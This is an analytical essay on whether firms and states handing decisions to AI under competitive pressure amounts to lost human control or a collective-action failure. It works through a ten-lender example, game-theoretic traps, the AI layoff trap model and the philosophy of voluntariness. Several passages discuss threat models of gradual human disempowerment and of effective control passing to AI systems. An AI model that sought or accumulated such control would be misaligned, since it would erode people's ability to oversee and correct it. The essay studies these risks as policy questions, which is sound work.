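# Is Competitive Delegation to AI a Loss of Human Control or a Failure of Collective Action?

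## The question and the three answers to it

Companies, armies and public offices increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions that employees used to make, such as whom to hire or which applicant gets a loan. Each organisation chooses this for itself, often because its rivals have done so or soon will. Suppose this competitive delegation goes so far that people no longer steer the combined result, although people chose every step. Some researchers call that outcome a loss of human control. Others call it a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if all had held back. One can also argue that people who delegate, and who gain by it, are using their control and have lost nothing.

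The answer matters because it suggests a remedy. Someone who sees a loss of control will want tighter control over the AI systems, while someone who sees a failure of collective action will want agreements among the people who deploy them. Someone who sees neither may reasonably leave things alone.

### Delegation, as opposed to seizure

Delegating to an AI system means giving it the task of making or carrying out decisions that people used to make, while someone keeps formal authority over it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how people use AI programs that act on their behalf, treats delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also requires that responsibility and accountability move with the authority, and that both sides have clear roles and grounds for trust. This is a definition of delegation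 done well. A bank that lets a model approve loans, when no one at the bank could say who answers for a bad one, has delegated under the first definition but does not meet the second.

Delegation begins with people handing decisions to AI, whereas in the better-known stories about dangerous AI, a system with its own goals outwits its makers and takes power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, lists delegation as a separate route to loss of control, alongside a person deliberately releasing a dangerous system and automated AI research outrunning its safeguards. In the paper's account, people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Firms that refuse to let AI guide decisions fall behind firms that do, and work speeds up until only more AI can keep pace with it. Staff lose the skills they would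 need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes like switching off the power grid, which is possible but would do too much harm. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI would lose to one that has it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that effective control ends up with the AIs, but this does not necessarily follow from people losing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that disruption alone can cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it. Published definitions of loss of control mostly concern people's failure to constrain an AI system, so they don't cover this case well.

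### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state the worry most fully in *Position*, a paper they first circulated in January 2025 and presented that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They call the outcome gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation, without AI seizing power. Their argument has six claims.

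1. Large social systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them openly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to function at all.
3. As AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
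4. Social systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, for example, and the regulation into more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems at once, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

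The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whether or not it holds elections. That reason weakens if automated firms supply the revenue and automated forces supply the security. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the argument, praises a similar point about cultures, which have so far had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive, but will no longer have to once human labour is obsolete. It is hard to judge how much being needed protects people, because every society so far has needed them.

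Firms and states go along with the process mostly because of competitive pressure, meaning the profit, market share or security they would lose by holding back while their rivals delegate. A company that keeps people in jobs which AI does faster and more cheaply has to charge more or earn less, and its investors can move their money. A state that restrains automation at home risks slower growth and a weaker army than its neighbours. So a government might believe all six claims and still press on, since stopping alone would do it great harm and barely slow the overall process.

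None of this requires an AI system with goals of its own. A bank's model may only estimate who will repay, exactly as the bank wishes. People disagree about whether such obedience would be enough to prevent the outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the story depend either on AI that fails to do what people want or on power concentrating among a few humans.

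Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people lose most of their power to shape events compared with AI systems, though they may live comfortably and even grow richer. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. The distinction matters for the whole dispute because hardly anyone would describe starvation as a successful use of control, but it is much harder to say whether a rich population that decides very little has lost control, and many people might choose to live that way.

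Permanence also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or ruin human civilisation, does not count dependence or temporary delegation as permanent disempowerment. Its definition requires that people lose the practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and that they have no realistic way to regain it. Almost nothing that firms do with AI today would meet this standard on its own, and the concern is the combined effect of the separate steps.

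The concern is also older than the technology. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) traced the idea that technology has escaped human direction through two centuries of writing. It also described "technological drift", in which many innovations interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage on a similar kind of drift in his magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). It described how humanity might come to depend on machines so heavily that it would have no practical choice but to accept their decisions, without people voluntarily handing over power or machines seizing it. The passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned his crimes but felt compelled to confront his reasoning on this one point.

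### Ten lenders

In a simple example of the dispute, ten lenders compete in one market. Each uses AI models to decide on loan applications and employs human reviewers who check the models' decisions and can overturn them. Each lender has to choose whether to keep its reviewers.

A lender that drops its reviewers keeps all the money it saves. But the reviewers also catch mistakes that the ten models share, such as approving the same kind of bad loan when house prices are about to fall. With fewer reviewers in the market, many loans are more likely to fail together, which would hurt all ten lenders, including any that had kept their reviewers. Most of the risk added by one lender's decision therefore falls on the other nine. If the saving exceeds the lender's own share of that risk, it drops its reviewers whatever the others do, and all ten can end up worse off than if they had all kept them.

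The lenders are invented, but theory supports the pattern. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the best candidate still available on its list. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people on average if both used human evaluators. Part of the explanation is that firms using the same ranking also share its mistakes. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second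 choice, whereas an independent evaluator's first choice might still have been available.

In this model the damage occurs in ordinary times. Lenders also face the more familiar danger of correlated failure, in which bad conditions cause a shared method to fail for everyone who relies on it at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss that danger too, and cite the credit-scoring methods that failed together in the financial crisis. Their theorem establishes that sensible adoption can leave every adopter worse off, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives bounds on the loss in a closely related model.

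### Three readings

Suppose all ten lenders drop their reviewers. On the loss-of-control reading, the lenders and their customers have lost control of the market's safety, even though people chose every step. This reading is supported by the fact that no lender can now get the outcome it prefers by changing its own conduct. Winner describes a similar real case, taken from a study by Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, took up snowmobiles because the machines made herding faster. The reindeer went half wild and bore fewer calves, the cost of the machines pushed many families out of herding, and a fairly equal society soon had clear winners and losers. The Skolts had chosen the snowmobile but none of these consequences. In a passage quoted in *Reframing Technocracy* (2018), Winner proposed that in such cases we should ask "What governs?" before asking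 who does. The parallel is imperfect, since the herders did not foresee the consequences and the lenders may foresee theirs. If anything, this difference helps the loss-of-control reading, because the lenders would be going ahead despite knowing the outcome.

Defenders of the collective-action reading reply that control was never lost *to* anything. The loan models did not resist anyone. Ten executives could sign an agreement tomorrow, or a regulator could require reviewers at every lender, and the problem would be over. Seymour Melman, an early critic of talk about runaway weapons technology whom Winner quotes, wrote that "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He feared that if people saw themselves as captives of technology, they would be discouraged from doing anything about the people in charge. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection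 to the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that it contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and that it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, which is not how societies have usually behaved. He borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable. It is less decisive about what to call the slide if it happens anyway, because each firm in a competitive market decides only for itself and cannot stop the others from delegating.

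The exercise-of-control reading starts from the fact that delegation is ordinary. Shareholders appoint managers and patients defer to surgeons, and nobody thinks they lose control of their companies or their health by doing so. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as a primary mechanism of human organisation, with a long record of working arrangements to learn from. Chin and colleagues add that people might keep control of the things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. The reading clearly fits the lenders' decisions, since each wanted cheaper lending, chose an effective means and got what it wanted, and borrowers may have gained too. It is weaker as an account of the crash, which no lender wanted. Ordinary delegation also has conditions. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves make continuous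 monitoring part of delegation. The lenders gave up something close to that monitoring to save money.

### What the answer depends on

The readings share most of the facts about the lenders' market, so more facts about that market will not settle the dispute, but answers to several narrower questions might. One is whether competition really does turn ten lenders' sensible decisions into a result that none of them wanted, as the example assumes. If it seldom does, the dispute is largely academic. Another is whether a lender that would go bankrupt by keeping its reviewers can be said to have *chosen* to drop them, since the exercise-of-control reading depends on that choice being real.

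Control might require only that people get what they want, or it might require that they could still change course if they wanted something else. On the more demanding view, a lender's control depends largely on whether it could rebuild its review team years later, after the experienced staff have left and loan volume has grown beyond what they could handle. It is also unclear who had control in the first place. Each lender controlled its own lending, but the ten lenders may never have been able to decide anything together, and humanity is a far larger and looser group. Would the market end up in the same place even if every lender's AI did exactly what that lender wanted? And if the crash comes, who should answer for it, when all ten lenders contributed and none could have prevented it alone?

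## How sensible individual choices produce a result nobody wants

Ten lenders can each make a sensible decision and all end up worse off. Whether this happens depends on how much a lender saves by dropping its human reviewers, how much harm follows and who bears it. The figures below are hypothetical.

### The lenders' choice in numbers

Suppose one of ten lenders saves $3 million a year by dropping its reviewers, and this raises the market's expected annual losses from bad loans by $10 million. All ten lenders share those losses equally, so its rivals bear $9 million while it bears $1 million and still gains $2 million overall.

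This holds whatever the other nine lenders decide, because the harm from their decisions affects the lender whether or not it keeps its own reviewers.

| Rivals without reviewers | Lender keeps its reviewers | Lender drops its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 6 | −6 | −4 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

In every row, a lender does better by 2 if it drops its reviewers. But if all ten lenders drop them, each saves 3 and loses 10, ending at −7 instead of the 0 it would have had if all ten had kept them. This doesn't require anyone to be foolish or badly informed. The lenders could study the table together, agree that it is correct, and still dismiss their reviewers.

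The trap arises only when a lender saves more than its own share of the harm it causes but less than the whole harm. If dropping reviewers saved 12, all ten lenders would do it and each would end up 2 better off. If the market had only three lenders, each would bear about 3.3 of the 10 in harm it caused. That is more than the original saving, so all three would keep their reviewers without any agreement. The trap is therefore more likely in a market with many lenders than in one with few.

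An agreement doesn't need all ten lenders to be worth joining. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a study of either-or choices that affect other people, treated the smallest group that can gain by holding back as a crucial number. Here it is four. If four lenders keep their reviewers and six don't, the four get −6 each, slightly better than the −7 they would get if everyone dropped theirs. The other six get −3 each, and any of the four could get −4 by leaving while its partners stayed. But the remaining three would then get −7, no better than if they gave up too, and if they did, the one that left would also get −7. A group of exactly four might therefore hold together, provided its members can see who still has reviewers and can respond. In a group of seven, the remaining six would still gain by staying after one left, so a threat to disband would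 be less believable.

### Four different traps

People often use several names for such situations interchangeably. The differences matter because a remedy that works for one trap can fail for another.

The lenders' table describes a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the original story, the police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both keep quiet than if both confess. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two hiring firms are in the same position. A lender that fully believes its rivals' promises still gains 2 by dropping its own reviewers, so talking is not enough. The lenders need something that changes the payoffs, such as a contract with penalties or a law.

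In an *assurance game*, holding back pays as long as enough others do it too. Suppose investors charge a lender without reviewers an extra 4, but only while at least five of its nine rivals still have theirs. Below that number, investors regard missing reviewers as normal. A lender now expects to lose 2 by dropping its reviewers if it thinks most rivals will keep theirs, but still expects to gain 2 if it thinks most will drop them. The market can settle at 0 for everyone or at −7 for everyone, and in either case no lender gains by changing alone. Talking can be enough to reach the better outcome, because a lender that trusts its rivals' promises to keep their reviewers wants to keep its own. If the lenders are already at −7, though, several have to restore their reviewers at the same time.

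Schelling's hockey players could be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins injured his head in 1969, *Newsweek* reported on why players still went without helmets. One player admitted that it was foolish but said he did it because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he added. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Some players thought that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If that is true whatever the others wear, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Others feared ridicule, which would fade once most players wore helmets, so they face an assurance game. A rule would solve both problems, while a public pledge might solve only the second.

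A rule can also change what a choice means to other people. Schelling points out that wearing a helmet by choice may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a lender that keeps its reviewers might look old-fashioned to investors until the law requires every lender to have them.

Schelling suggests that weapons may also fit the assurance game. Someone may want to carry a gun only if other people do, and he asks whether the same might be true of nations and nuclear weapons. If a state would hand military decisions to AI only because it expects its rivals to, reliable inspections could keep all of them from doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would still want to hand over those decisions after confirming that its rivals had not.

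A *commons* is a resource that many people can use and that each use depletes. Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the idea famous with a pasture open to all. Each herder gets the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals and together they ruin the pasture. The herders' incentives resemble the lenders', but some grazing is harmless and even desirable, so the herders have to decide how much to allow and who gets to do it.

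The lenders would have a similar problem if the market could absorb the shared mistakes of three lenders and losses began only with the fourth. The group would then do best if three lenders dropped their reviewers and seven kept them, but the lenders would have to settle which three. In Schelling's analysis of the commons, those who hold back can end up worse off than in the free-for-all unless the others compensate them or everyone takes turns. An agreement to use less AI could fail over who has to hold back, even if every firm accepted that the total was too high.

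Hardin thought users could avoid overusing a shared resource only through private property or coercion by the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users often govern themselves. She collected cases in which users of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems had made and enforced their own rules, in some places for centuries. The systems that lasted tended to limit clearly who could use the resource and to give users a say in the rules. Monitors were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders. Ostrom objected that the prisoner's dilemma had misled people about such cases, because the police keep the prisoners apart, while fishers can talk to each other and change the rules. Later laboratory experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues partly support both sides. Anonymous participants who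 could not communicate overused a shared resource, and letting them talk reduced the overuse.

Ten lenders in one city might be able to agree on rules and enforce them, as Ostrom's fishers did, because they are few, they know each other, and they will still be dealing with each other in ten years. Thousands of firms in dozens of industries meet hardly any of Ostrom's conditions for cooperation, and a firm can hide how much it relies on AI more easily than a fisher can hide a boat.

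In a *race to the bottom*, the players are governments or regulators, which weaken their rules to attract firms. Suppose two countries require human reviewers for loans, and a lender based in either country can serve customers in both. If one country drops the requirement, lenders move there and bring jobs and tax revenue, while both countries share the losses when loans go bad. The governments' choice may be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on whether each would still want to weaken its rules if the other kept its own. This race is especially troublesome because it undermines the obvious remedy for the other traps, a law that binds every lender. A country with many customers can resist by requiring reviewers for every loan to its residents, wherever the lender is based.

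Governments can favour delegation without racing. The first version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that employers must meet minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. These rules protect workers, but they also give employers a financial reason to replace them.

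### The AI layoff trap

In the lenders' market, the harm is bad loans. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyzes a case where the harm is lost sales. Firms replace workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and every firm in the sector earns less. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

Their model has four main quantities:

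- *s* is the cost saving per task, which equals the wage minus the cost of having AI do the task.
- *l* is the demand lost per task, meaning the spending that the sector loses when AI takes over a worker's task.
- *k* is the integration friction, which determines how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves on from its easiest tasks.
- *N* is the number of firms, all of them identical.

Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. One more automated task saves it *s*. The task also costs the firm *k* times the share it has already automated, because the remaining tasks are harder. Finally, the sector's revenue falls by *l*, but the firms split that revenue equally, so only *l*/*N* of the loss falls on the firm that caused it. The firm carries on until the saving no longer exceeds these two costs, which happens when its automated share reaches

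(*s* − *l*/*N*) / *k*.

If the firms decided together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole of *l* and stop at

(*s* − *l*) / *k*.

Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by an amount that it cannot influence, so the first formula gives its best choice whatever they do.

Suppose the wage is 1 and the AI cost is 0.3, so *s* is 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products and recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs workers 0.7 in income and the sector 0.35 in sales, so *l* is 0.35. Suppose also that *k* is 1 and there are four firms. Each firm counts only a quarter of the lost sales, so it automates 61% of its tasks, although joint profit would be highest at 35%. Compared with no automation, a firm gains about 0.061 per task-position (one worker's job, whoever or whatever does it) at 35% but only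 0.027 at 61%, which is less than half as much.

A firm that stopped at 35% while the other three went to 61% would do worse still. It would end up at about −0.008, below where it would have been if nobody had automated anything. When all four firms go to 61%, workers' income also falls, to 57% of its former level, compared with 75.5% if all four had stopped at 35%.

The firms in this example still end up slightly better off than before AI arrived, so this is not a strict prisoner's dilemma. A strict one requires automation without friction (*k* = 0) and a saving smaller than the demand it destroys (*s* < *l*). The ten lenders meet both conditions. With *s* = 3, *l* = 10, *N* = 10 and *k* = 0, the model predicts that every firm automates fully and ends up at −7.

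More competition makes the excess larger. A monopolist would stop automating at 35% because it bears all the lost demand, two firms would each go to about 53%, and the figure approaches 70% as the number of firms becomes very large. Better AI does not help either. If AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm expects to win sales from its rivals by automating further, but when they all do, no firm's market share grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect. They do not conclude that better AI makes people worse off overall, since higher output also lowers prices.

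The writer John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, reads the model as a version of Marx's view that competition coerces firms into acts that are rational for each of them but damage the system they depend on. The model's formulas cannot show whether such pressure makes a firm's choice unfree.

### Which remedies work in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies, two of which leave the level of automation unchanged. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, raises each firm's sales by an amount that does not depend on how much the firm automates, so its most profitable level of automation is still 61%. A tax on profits does not change the decision either, because if a firm keeps 70% of its profit, the choice that maximises its profit also maximises 70% of it. Both policies may do a lot for people who lose their jobs, but neither gives a firm a reason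 to dismiss fewer workers.

Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would suit them jointly. If workers recovered 60% of their lost pay instead of 30%, *l* would fall to 0.2 and the gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to 15. This is because the joint optimum would rise to 50% of tasks. Firms would automate slightly more than before, 65% of their tasks, because each layoff would cost them less in sales. Retraining therefore makes automation less harmful without slowing it, which matters to anyone worried about how many decisions people still make.

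Giving workers a share of the profits reduces automation slightly. Workers spend part of the money in the sector, so each firm bears a little more of the damage it causes. But even if firms gave workers *all* their profits, they would still automate 56% of their tasks in the example. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because only 12.5 cents of every dollar it gave away would return to it as sales.

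Workers can win severance pay by bargaining with their firm, and this helps in the same way as other replacement income. But the damage that the firm ignores falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in that bargaining. Bargaining among the firms would include them. If three of the four firms made a deal, they would cut AI's share of their work to 44%, while the fourth would stay at 61% and profit from the others' cuts. A deal among all four would reach the joint optimum, but each firm would gain by breaking it, and its rivals could not easily see how much of its work AI was doing.

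The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* instead blames slow wage growth on policy decisions that gave employers too much power, and recommends strengthening workers' bargaining position. This argument conflicts less with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's than it appears to, since it is mostly about how employers and workers divide the gains, while theirs is about firms destroying part of the gains. A union contract that covered every firm in a sector might address both problems, because it would bind all the firms at once, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not model that case.

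The remaining remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a tax on each automated task equal to the harm that automating it does to the firm's rivals. In the example, the rate is about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the wage, and it brings automation down to exactly 35%. For the ten lenders, the equivalent is a charge of 9 for dropping reviewers, although any charge above 2 would change their decision.

In the example, if the government keeps the tax revenue, each firm ends up at about −0.031, worse than the 0.027 it gets from the untaxed race. Unless firms get the money back, they therefore have good reason to oppose a tax that corrects their collective mistake. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers. They acknowledge that one country's tax could push automation abroad, which would bring back the race to the bottom. The government would also have to measure how much each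 firm automates.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, stated that only such a tax could correct the excess. The later abstract that Ganz quotes drops "only" but still says the other remedies cannot eliminate the excess. In the model, however, either full replacement of lost income or an enforceable agreement among all the firms would eliminate it.

These results depend on a simplified model that covers one sector, one period and identical firms. In its basic form, wages never change and owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that falling wages and spending by owners reduce the excess without removing it. The assumption that workers spend half their income in their own sector is harder to accept, because call-centre staff, for example, do not spend half their pay on call-centre services.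 The figure makes more sense if the "sector" is most of the economy, but then investment and government spending could replace much of the lost demand.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe that looking at a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. They suggest looking for mass layoffs together with falling profits as a test. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so that combination would be hard to explain without something like their mechanism. They accept that displacement has not yet reached the scale this would require, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. Their reasoning about incentives is sound given their assumptions, but the size of the effect in a real economy is unknown.

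### What the models leave out

These models all measure profit, but the dispute is about control, and profit can rise while control falls. If dropping reviewers saved each lender 12, all ten would drop them and gain. The lenders would have no collective-action problem, because none of them would be worse off, but the market would still depend just as heavily on AI models that no one checks. The prisoner's dilemma can't be used to show that this is a loss of control, and anyone who calls every such outcome a coordination failure has to explain what the lenders failed to coordinate on.

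The layoff model has the same limitation. Its joint optimum of 35% automation is the level that maximizes the firms' combined profit, and nothing in the model implies that people could still direct the firms at 35% but not at 61%. Monopoly also solves the problem in this model, because a single firm bears all the harm it causes, but few people who worry about losing control would be reassured if one company ran the whole sector.

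The models also assume that firms stay in the market whatever they choose. Real firms can fail, and this produces a second mechanism, selection, which works even if nobody calculates anything. Selection depends on how firms perform relative to each other, so it can favour a practice that harms the whole group. In the lenders' market, a lender without reviewers is always 3 ahead of a rival that has them, even when everybody is losing money, because the shared losses hit both equally. If nine lenders have dropped their reviewers, for example, those nine are at −6 and the tenth is at −9. If investors abandon whichever lender does worst, they will keep abandoning lenders that have reviewers. After some years, no surviving lender will have reviewers, although no executive ever changed their mind.

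Kulveit and colleagues rely on this mechanism when they predict that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who don't. They add two reasons why the pressure may grow. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors will prefer firms that can expand by copying. And once people expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it. Fewer young people train as loan reviewers, good reviewers become scarce and expensive, and dropping them saves more. In the lenders' example, the saving rises from 3 to 4 or 5, partly because people expected AI to take over the work.

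Selection makes voluntary restraint by responsible leaders less likely to last, because those who hold back may lose their market. But selection is often slow and imprecise. A lender with loyal customers or cheap funding can stay 3 behind its rivals for a long time.

### When competition punishes careless delegation

The example so far has assumed that the harm from dropping reviewers falls mostly on other lenders. In practice, a lender bears much of the cost of its own bad loans. If a lender that dropped its reviewers bore 4 of the 10 in harm itself, it would save 3 and lose 4, so self-interest would lead every lender to keep its reviewers. Competition would then drive out careless lenders instead of careful ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, but this holds only if oversight costs a firm more than the mistakes it prevents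 would cost that firm.

Competition may correct ordinary mistakes by a single firm's AI better than a regulator could. A lender whose model approves applicants who are very unlikely to repay will see its losses rise within months, while careful rivals lend at lower rates and take its customers. Insurers and investors can demand proof that someone is checking the AI's work. Firms also learn from each other's mistakes, so an early, embarrassing failure can slow a whole industry down.

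Competition works less well against mistakes that the ten lenders share. If all their models misjudge what happens when house prices fall, the error may cost nothing for a decade and then cause losses for all of them in the same month. Until then, the lender that paid for reviewers looks inefficient. When the losses come, it suffers from its rivals' failures too, so being careful may not put it ahead. Competition would probably lead the lenders to keep the checks that catch their own frequent errors and drop the ones that guard against rare errors they share.

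The discipline may weaken further as AI improves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. A reviewer who finds one error in ten thousand decisions has little reason to look closely at the next decision.

Even people who would bear the harm themselves aren't always deterred. Hockey players in 1969 went without helmets although they were risking mainly their own heads. Don Awrey, one of those players, told *Newsweek* that seeing Green's injury had convinced him to start wearing a helmet, whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that people who watched the games on Boston television knew he still didn't.

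## Whether a choice made under competitive pressure is voluntary

Suppose investors close any of the ten lenders that loses more than $8 million in a year. On the earlier figures, a lender whose nine rivals have all dropped their human reviewers loses $9 million if it keeps its own and $7 million if it doesn't, so it has to drop its reviewers or close. Its directors study the figures and vote to drop the reviewers. Nobody has threatened them and they know what they are doing, but it is hard to say whether they acted voluntarily.

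The view that competitive delegation is an exercise of human control depends partly on whether choices made under pressure are voluntary. Philosophers disagree about this, and have mostly discussed it with workers in mind who must take a bad job or go hungry.

### Options that others narrowed within their rights

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether a choice is voluntary depends on what limited the person's options, not on how few they had. If nature limited them, the choice is voluntary. For example, people who walk somewhere do so voluntarily, even if they would rather have flown unaided. If other people limited them, the choice is voluntary as long as those people had the right to act as they did.

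Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each person is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next pair, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Each of them would have preferred any of the twenty-five people who are already married. Nozick thinks that if they marry each other, they do so voluntarily, since nobody wronged them by choosing someone else. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve.

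The tenth lender resembles the last couple. On Nozick's account, it drops its reviewers voluntarily if its nine rivals had the right to drop theirs, even though it would otherwise have closed. A firm has no right to demand that its rivals keep their prices up, but it may have a better complaint if their careless lending puts it in danger. If they violated its rights, its choice was not voluntary on Nozick's account. The tenth lender's options and its directors' reasoning would be the same in both cases.

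Nozick is right that other people's decisions narrow almost every choice. If that alone made a choice involuntary, hardly anything people do in a market would be voluntary. But his definition has the strange implication that a rightly convicted burglar stays in his cell voluntarily, because the court and the guards acted within their rights.

The definition also makes it hard to defend markets on the grounds that people trade in them voluntarily. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that libertarian defences of the unregulated market depend on a definition of voluntariness that already contains moral judgements, and that Nozick's version is fatally flawed. If a choice is voluntary only when everyone has acted within their rights, a defender of the market must first show that people have the right to act as they do. It is therefore circular to argue that lenders should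 be free to drop their reviewers *because* each does so voluntarily.

### Acting because there is no acceptable alternative

Serena Olsaretti's own definition, which she developed further in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), is that a person acts non-voluntarily if they act *because* they have no acceptable alternative, and voluntarily otherwise. The definition does not refer to rights. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard, probably one of well-being, so someone who considers every drink but champagne unacceptable still chooses champagne voluntarily.

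She separates voluntariness from freedom with two examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and wants to leave but would die crossing it. Nobody stops her, so she is free to go, but her staying is not voluntary. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that no one can get through. She isn't free to leave, but she likes the city and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily.

The tenth lender's position resembles Daisy's, because no one forbids it to keep its reviewers but it would not survive if it did. Each of the nine lenders before it could have kept its reviewers when it made its decision, since even a lender with eight careless rivals loses only $8 million and stays open. Dropping them was more profitable. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, which refines Olsaretti's definition, Colburn (2008) argues that an option doesn't become unacceptable merely because another is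 much better. A prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't make anyone's choice involuntary just by making one option more profitable.

Once all ten lenders have dropped their reviewers, any lender that brought its reviewers back alone would lose $9 million and close. The first nine lenders dropped theirs voluntarily but now can't afford to bring them back, so whether they "chose" to delegate depends on whether the question is about their original decision or their current situation.

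Whether a company's choice is voluntary also depends on how closing would affect people, since a company has no well-being of its own. A shareholder who owns small stakes in hundreds of firms can easily bear the loss of one. A family that has mortgaged its house to keep the company going may not be able to. Many executives would find another job. The claim that competition leaves no acceptable alternative is often more convincing for states, because a country that loses a war can lose far more than money. However, few decisions to automate government work carry that risk.

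Colburn makes three further points that matter for firms and states under pressure, the first of which concerns false beliefs. A robber points an empty gun at Hilda, a bank manager, and she opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. Refusing was an acceptable alternative, but she didn't know that, so she acts non-voluntarily. Grace, another manager, faces a loaded gun that she thinks is empty, and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, although refusing would have got her shot. A government that automates its air defences because it wrongly thinks a rival has done so may be in Hilda's position, and accurate information about the rival could be enough to give it a real choice.

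Motives can also be mixed. On Colburn's version, a choice is non-voluntary only if avoiding serious harm is the sole reason for it. A lender that had to drop its reviewers to survive therefore acts voluntarily if it would have dropped them anyway for the savings. Many firms that say competition forced them to adopt AI probably also wanted to adopt it. When a firm's directors vote for different reasons, it may be impossible to say why the firm acted.

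Colburn thinks a heavy drinker who quits because drink will eventually kill him does so voluntarily, since one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. By the same reasoning, a lender that could afford its reviewers this year but not for five more years acts voluntarily if it drops them now. This result is awkward when competition is gradual, because a firm might not face an unacceptable alternative until the last moment, even though anyone could have foreseen this years earlier.

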